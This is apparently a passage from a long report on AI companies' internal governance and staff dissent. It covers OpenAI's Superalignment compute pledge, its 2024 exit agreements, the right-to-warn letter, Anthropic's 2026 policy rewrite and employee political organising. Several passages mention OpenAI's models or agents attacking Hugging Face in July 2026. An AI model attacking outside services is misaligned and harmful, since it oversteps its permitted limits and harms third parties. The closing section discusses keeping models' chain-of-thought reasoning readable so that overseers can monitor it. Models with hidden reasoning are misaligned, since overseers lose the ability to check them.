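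The letter also doesn't show how the same employees would have voted on an amendment to a safety policy. They signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board, and fear for the company and the value of their shares. Most of these motives wouldn't apply to a vote on one clause of a safety policy, though concern about share value would if the clause hindered a profitable release. In a secret ballot, employees who agreed with the board could also vote that way without Altman or anyone else finding out.

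## Departures from OpenAI and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Almost all of OpenAI's employees supported the campaign that brought Altman back in November 2023. The safety researchers who fell out with management over the following months were a much smaller group. About 25 people worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, but the team had no means of enforcing the promise. Its members could complain or leave, and anyone who left risked losing a great deal of money by saying why.

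### The 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is one of an AI company's largest costs. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the team.

The wording let OpenAI interpret its promise in many ways. The company promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so the new team could not claim the full 20%. OpenAI also set no timetable. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

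Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. The team had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI could still have made up the difference in the fourth year on the most generous timetable, but it disbanded the team after ten months. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

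A staff veto over changes to safety policy would not have helped much here, because OpenAI never amended the pledge. Executives instead turned down repeated requests for chips. The pledge also concerned resources and was not part of a safety policy. To protect it, staff would have needed a right to enforce it or a say over the budget.

### The resignations

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the rest of their team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended by telling the colleagues who were staying, "I am counting on you," and urging them to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

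Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. But they described a different approach, which emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theoretical work to make more powerful future models safe.

Others had left before the two leaders. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted departures since November 2023 among staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person. One of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

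Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the November revolt, though another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, although he didn't resign until six months later. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

### How the exit agreements worked

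OpenAI had power over employees who left because most of their expected pay often came as equity, a stake in the company that vested in stages. Documents that Vox obtained in May 2024 show how OpenAI made vested equity conditional, though employees tended to assume it was theirs for good.

OpenAI gave departing employees a general release to sign, which barred them from ever criticising the company and required them to keep the agreement secret. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to Vox reporting quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In return, employees who signed got only the right to keep equity they had already earned.

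Under the rules of the company that held the equity, anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested stake. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days.

Another former employee refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers, like the share sale that Thrive Capital had led. He would still have owned the shares but might never have been able to sell them. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even though it had threatened to make that equity almost worthless to its owner.

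Secrecy made the terms harder to resist, because those who signed could not warn colleagues about them, and people still at the company could hardly organise against a document they had not seen. In Hirschman's framework, employees who chose exit also had to give up voice.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to The Decoder, he said it would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still could not say everything, because he remained bound by confidentiality agreements he had signed when he joined.

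Some people signed without feeling threatened. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion where former staff described what they had signed, one wrote that the possibility of losing equity had almost certainly never occurred to them. Lawyers later told this person that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet when they have a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake.

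### How publicity ended the threat

Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then obtained incorporation papers from April 2023 that contained the clauses and Altman's signature. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

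The following Wednesday, Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and removed it from the standard exit papers.

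Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. It also did not rule out excluding a critic from a share sale, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

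Kahn's report on the missing compute appeared in the same week, but OpenAI did not bring the Superalignment team back. The most likely reason it dropped the clause but did not restore the team is that removing a clause from a form was easy, while honouring the compute pledge would have meant taking chips away from products and other research. The threat to vested equity also worried every employee who owned some, including people with no particular interest in the long-term risks of AI. Given Kwon's remark, OpenAI might have dropped the clause anyway, but it released the people who had already signed only after the terms became public.

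### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four were current OpenAI employees and seven were former ones, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

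All four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously, as did two of the former employees. Seven months earlier, more than 700 OpenAI staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The comparison is rough, because it is unknown how many people had the chance to sign the right-to-warn letter, but it fits the signatories' complaint that some of them reasonably feared retaliation.

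The right-to-warn letter argued that AI companies know things outsiders do not, such as what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories did not believe that special forms of corporate governance could overcome those incentives. The letter argued that until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people able to hold them accountable, but confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

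Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve the problem, because it focuses on illegal activity and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried the signatories. If a company weakened a voluntary safeguard and then released a more dangerous model, an engineer who reported this might be exposing a serious risk without being able to point to any broken law.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

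- A company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It would help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
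- It would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

On the last point, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public.

All four principles concern the right to speak. The signatories did not ask for a vote on releases or for the power to refuse a change in safety policy, so a company could accept every principle, hear a warning from each of its researchers, and still release the model. The principles would still help employees who did have such a vote, since people cannot vote sensibly on a risk that their colleagues are not allowed to describe.

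### What companies and legislators did next

Some companies have since adopted parts of what the letter proposed. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets up an anonymous complaints procedure and limits non-disparagement terms, which covers much of the first principle and some of the second. Google DeepMind, where one of the letter's signatories worked, still had its lifelong ban on criticism in autumn 2026.

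California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) includes whistleblower protections. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed who could qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An employee at a covered company may therefore lack the law's protection.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation, as long as they reasonably believed they were reporting a security vulnerability or an "AI violation".

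The bill partly addresses the letter's complaint about risks that are not yet illegal. It defines a violation to include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. An employee could therefore report a company for ignoring a known danger. It is less clear that they could report a board for raising the threshold at which its safeguards apply, unless they connected the change to a specific danger.

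The bill has moved slowly. A May 2026 copy of Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed no action after the bill's introduction. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

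They would then face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear how Democrats will approach AI. The bill has support from both parties, so the change in control need not hurt its chances.

Another federal proposal could affect California's protections. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which includes a subtitle on whistleblower protections. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would also override state laws on AI model development, including California's frontier safety law, for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, employees in California might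 have to rely on the bill's protections.

In July the same two representatives introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary, rather than a company's staff, suspend or restrict the company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one week to act before its election break, and that substantive action was unlikely in the near term.

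Even a good whistleblower law may be hard to use, because an employee has to show why the company punished them. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and outsiders have almost no way to test that. A law against retaliation protects the employee's job and pay but not the safety rule they were defending, so the company could keep its change to the rule even if the employee won their case in full.

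### What the departures achieved

People who left OpenAI in 2024 told the public things that would otherwise have been hard to learn. Leike confirmed under his own name that his team had been short of compute. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit terms made them easy to understand, because people could see what one researcher stood to lose. Within a week of the first report on those terms, OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to vested equity, which left later critics with much less to lose by speaking out.

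But the company also lost many of the people most likely to object. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over from Leike, had left by August, as had at least seven other researchers named by Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, estimated that nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. His estimate does not show how many resigned in protest, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

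In September 2024, OpenAI set up a mission alignment team to promote its stated goal of making AGI benefit everyone. It later broke up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Staying might not have achieved more. Leike and his colleagues had spent months asking for compute through the proper channels, and executives had kept refusing. The researchers had no formal power over the decision, so they gave up none by resigning. If staff had been given a vote on it, resigning would have meant losing that vote.

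Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo could describe OpenAI as it was in April 2024, but for later events, journalists depended on people with more recent knowledge. Kahn's sources would talk only anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

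## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite and the staff who objected

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and published its reasons, whereas OpenAI let its compute pledge lapse without ever amending it. Anthropic had previously promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, but under the new policy, whether it must stop depends largely on its competitors.

### The old promise and the new one

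Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The rules required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

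That promise applied whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. An appendix sets out three situations involving competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
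- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay for as long as it needs to match their safety.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

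Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to finish a model like that, and Anthropic cannot show that its own is safe. The old promise required Anthropic to stop. Neither of the new commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its rival has no strong safety case. Anthropic may therefore go ahead, so the new policy is looser than the old one.

Other parts of version 3.0 added to Anthropic's obligations. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though the roadmap's goals are targets, not hard commitments. If employees had voted on version 3.0 as a package, they would have had to accept the weaker pause commitment to get the new reports, or refuse both. A staff veto would not have removed the advantage Tsebelis attributes to the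 agenda setter, who chooses what goes into the package.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

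Anthropic (2026) described three further problems when it announced the new version. First, its tests could show that a model was near a danger threshold but often not whether the model had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

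One weakness of the old promise was that Anthropic had left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, so nobody knew exactly what the company would have to do to avoid a pause. It says it could have defined those levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. If employees had held a veto over amendments, executives would have had more reason to write easy definitions, so the veto would have protected the promise only if it also covered the definitions.

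The competition argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on anyway. But every company can make it, and each company that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. The promise to match careful competitors is meant to break this cycle. However, it depends on strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

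Anthropic changed the rule before its models reached the levels where a pause was most likely, so employees had no specific release to oppose. At Google, by comparison, opponents of military AI could organise against a specific contract.

### Who approved the rewrite

Under version 3.0, the board approves amendments in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the new governance commitments are similar to those in the previous policy, so the rewrite probably went through the same procedure.

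The trust was consulted, but only the directors had a veto, and the trust had not yet appointed most of them when the rewrite took effect. Seven weeks later, on 14 April, Anthropic announced that a new appointment meant trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board", in a statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

The trust does have a veto over some decisions made under the policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust could therefore refuse in the example of the careless rival. But the board could later amend the policy to remove that power, and would only have to consult the trust first.

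The amendment procedure does not require executives to show staff a draft or ask for their views, and Anthropic's announcement does not describe consulting staff, though executives may have discussed the rewrite internally. The company promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can leave outsiders no time to object.

Anthropic has also amended the policy often. It lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and it issued version 3.4 on 8 July. If every change had needed staff consent, including the February rewrite, employees would have voted five times in less than five months.

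### What staff could see and report

Employees who report a breach of the policy can choose between the officer responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must be able to take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

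This procedure covers fewer failures than it would have under the old policy. Training a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a commitment, and an employee could have reported it. Anthropic can now miss a roadmap goal without breaking a commitment, and it can revise the goals, though it says it will try not to lower them simply because it failed to meet them.

Version 3.0 also promised to show final, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic expects these employees to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. A later version instead guarantees access for at least 200 employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, so the guarantee covers fewer than 4% of employees. More may see the reports in practice, but if the whole workforce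 voted on an amendment, most voters might know little more about the risks than the public does.

### How employees argued about it

One employee defended the rewrite in a personal capacity on the day it came out, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The employee expected some people to be upset and conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

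That is a fair defence against a charge of breaking the rules, because the policy allowed Anthropic to change it this way. It is a weaker answer to people who had relied on the promise. If a company can withdraw a commitment whenever its competitors fail to match it, the commitment offers least protection when competition is fiercest. Someone could accept the defence and still conclude that another party should have had to agree to the change.

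As far as the public evidence shows, the two best-known resignations from Anthropic in 2026 were not about the rewrite. Mrinank Sharma, an AI safety researcher, left in February, the month the new version took effect. Financial Express (2026) reports that he published his resignation letter, warned that the "world is in peril" and planned to write and study poetry. The quoted warning is not about a specific company rule or decision, and the timing alone does not show that he left over the policy.

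Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on training new models with huge amounts of data, resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. He had joined Anthropic because he believed in its safety efforts, but he had left OpenAI only earlier that year, so he may well have arrived after the rewrite. In public posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

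Coxon rejected an argument very close to Anthropic's case for version 3.0, which was that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in the lead. He said that a private company had no business launching so large a gamble, and that trying to solve the safety problem quickly would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. But he did not name the rewrite as his reason for leaving. He told an interviewer that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing", and that incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had increased his concern.

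Group-chat messages had shown that many of the colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said the company was "trying its best" but had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not on track to have one. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him and that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

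Some of these people might still have voted for the rewrite. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising when AI improves itself. An employee who shares that view and thinks Anthropic is the most careful company in the race has a good reason to let it keep racing. By Coxon's own account, that was the common view inside the company. A staff ballot in February could therefore have approved version 3.0 even if most of the voters were frightened. Without a ballot or a survey, nobody can say how the staff would have voted.

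### Votes after the share listing

Anthropic's November 2026 listing gave employees a formal vote, the first in the company's published governance plans, but not on safety policy. The prospectus divides the shares into five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes four of them in detail, and *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times) adds the fifth, Class E, for employees.

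| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| F | The seven founders, through a company that owns a single share | 50.1% on most shareholder matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
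| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute their control. Their control ends only after the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days and a further 450-day transition has passed. The employees' Class E shares disappear at the same time, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

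According to thezvi, Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, so staff with large holdings to give away have the most influence. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the votes as covering "specified protections". None of these accounts includes safety policy amendments among those protections, and under the policy those amendments go to the board, not to shareholders.

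The new votes may even weaken an outside check on the company. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, whose job is to hold the company to its mission. If that is right, employees have gained a formal power over the trust that they can use only alongside the founders.

The trust's directors are now the people most likely to refuse a change to the policy. The trust can choose four of the seven directors, and those four could block an amendment the founders wanted if they voted together. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and Popular AI notes that the prospectus rules out any role for the trust in setting strategy. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of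 the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it chooses will make the policy harder to loosen only if they want something different from the founders, and the trustees have not yet shown publicly that they themselves do.

### Did staff slow the company down?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay. According to The Irish Times, he argued that AI companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Employees at several companies had spent that week urging their executives to pause, so the timing suggests staff pressure played some part.

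But Amodei had other reasons to write it. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and he had already signed that month's cross-company letter calling for the means to slow AI development. So he and many of the protesting staff had agreed on this question for weeks before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke and how strongly, but it probably did not give him the idea.

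Anthropic's statements do not settle the question. After Coxon's posts spread, a spokesperson told Ghaffary that the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". The spokesperson did not credit employees with the position, but companies seldom admit to giving in to their staff. The word "lawful" reflects AI companies' fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

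The September measures did not restore what the company had given up in February. In thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless its AI can help build better AI. Version 3.0 used the same reasoning, and neither the resignations nor the messages to executives had changed it.

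Because Anthropic now relies on the whole industry to slow down together, the laws it lobbies for matter more to safety than they did under the old policy. In autumn 2026, critics attacked a draft federal bill the company had been circulating privately. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary proved an imminent catastrophic risk to a single court in Washington. Each order to halt training would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

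Wiblin sees some sense in the proposal, since officials hostile to Anthropic could abuse a broader power. He still thinks it would make the power far too hard to use, and he urged Anthropic's employees to say so. He believes staff objections often work because AI companies fear losing people who decide their employer is in the wrong. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section that limits state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Much of that criticism came from outside, so it is unclear how much employees contributed.

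Wiblin's complaint about secrecy applies to employees as much as to the public, because staff cannot object to a draft they don't know about. A veto over the safety policy would not have helped them here either, since Anthropic could lobby for a weak law without changing its own rules.

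## Organised staff pressure at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI employees also objected to their company's politics in 2026, and they had a clearer success than Anthropic's employees did. In September, after months of complaints from staff, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers who had spoken out about safety.

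### Brockman's donations

The group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". By February 2026 Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given it $25 million and pledged another $25 million, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Some employees were already uncomfortable. They accepted that OpenAI had to deal with politicians, but thought the donations were larger than its business needed. Brockman answered that people at the company had never all agreed.

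At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group. One employee described the meeting to the newsletter Transformer, which published the account in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

OpenAI responded on 1 June with a public statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed to employees. The company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that no outside group spoke for OpenAI. It also criticised astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular one. Two researchers publicly welcomed the statement, and one noted that staff could now show it to congressional aides.

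The statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. He wrote in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denies that it or any affiliate has ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been treating the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's, a confusion that worried employees.

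The New York Times reported on 30 September that the Brockmans had backed out of the second donation. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

### How much of this the staff achieved

There is good evidence that employees complained. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages. According to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (*خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ*, 2026), staff warned in these messages that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic. Brockman expressed regret that the group's activities had reflected badly on the company. The evidence for the May meeting is weaker because it comes from one unnamed employee.

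The complaints may not have caused the decision, because Brockman was also under outside pressure. A campaign called QuitGPT had urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his donations to a pro-Trump super PAC. In June Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X. In July Brockman took over the ChatGPT business, which the boycott targeted.

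Still, the staff were probably the main cause. Brockman cited trouble inside OpenAI as his reason, and employees, unlike boycotters, could threaten to take their skills to a rival.

Their success was limited, however. The first $25 million had already gone to Leading the Future, which by late October was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The concession let Brockman keep his own money and did not require OpenAI to delay a model or change a safety rule.

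### The Illinois and California bills

Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. As examples, they cited OpenAI's support for a transparency bill in Illinois and its last-minute support for a California bill on independent audits of AI companies.

The sequence of events in Illinois fits their claim. OpenAI first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees expressed disappointment. Within weeks, the company dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. The shift was not industry-wide, since a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, opposed SB 315. So something particular to OpenAI probably affected its position, and staff objections are one possible cause.

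OpenAI gives another explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". That explanation is plausible for the California bill, which OpenAI backed after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is less convincing for Illinois, where the switch seems to have come before the attack. It is also hard to test, because AI capabilities are always advancing, so the company could give the same reason for almost any change of position.

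There may also have been a commercial motive, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to support state laws it can accept. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. Lehane proposed that SB 315 and similar laws in New York and California could become the model for a federal law, a strategy he called "reverse federalism".

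One person close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This gives the researchers' claim some support because it comes from a critic, though a frustrated critic might also exaggerate their role. Employees most likely made OpenAI change sides sooner than it otherwise would have, and executives had their own reasons for the change.

### A letter, a super PAC and a coalition

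Most of the complaints about Brockman went through OpenAI's internal channels. In the same months, employees at several AI companies organised in public.

The largest effort was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* reported more than 1,100 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies.

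The signatories included senior managers such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Executives could sign fairly easily because the letter was a request to the government rather than to their companies, and the request was for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

The companies' responses were similarly cautious. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Neither statement committed the company to slowing its own work.

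Just after the open letter was published, the blogger Zvi (2026) compared the signatures with LinkedIn's employee counts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and estimated that about 4% of the companies' staff had signed. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later guessed 8% to 10%. By then the letter had 1,386 signatories, so her guess implies a combined workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, while Zvi had counted more than 26,000. Zvi also noticed that the best-known researchers were much more likely to have signed.

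By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future, and the employees' gifts came to less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given that group. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers, organisers, policy experts and "everyday people", so it gives AI staff a way to spend money on elections but does not represent them at work.

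The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff comes closer to doing that. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, it aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving their companies to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten adds that the coalition supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. Neither account mentions a pledge members must sign or an action they must take.

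The Astral Codex Ten post describes what such a group could do. If OpenAI's leaders ordered researchers to build a new kind of model whose reasoning people cannot easily monitor, the researchers could jointly refuse. If Sam Altman replied that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, they could ask an employee group at Anthropic whether its members would strike to prevent that. Competition law makes such an agreement risky for the companies, but the post argues that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. As long as both groups held together, their refusal would protect a safeguard that no company dares to keep alone.

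### Three dismissals

By the time Mishkin announced the coalition, some OpenAI researchers were already campaigning on that question. Reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is one of the few ways to see how a model reaches a decision. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on why companies should preserve the ability to read them, and Wang was a co-author. In August 2026, Balesni and colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models with hidden reasoning. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

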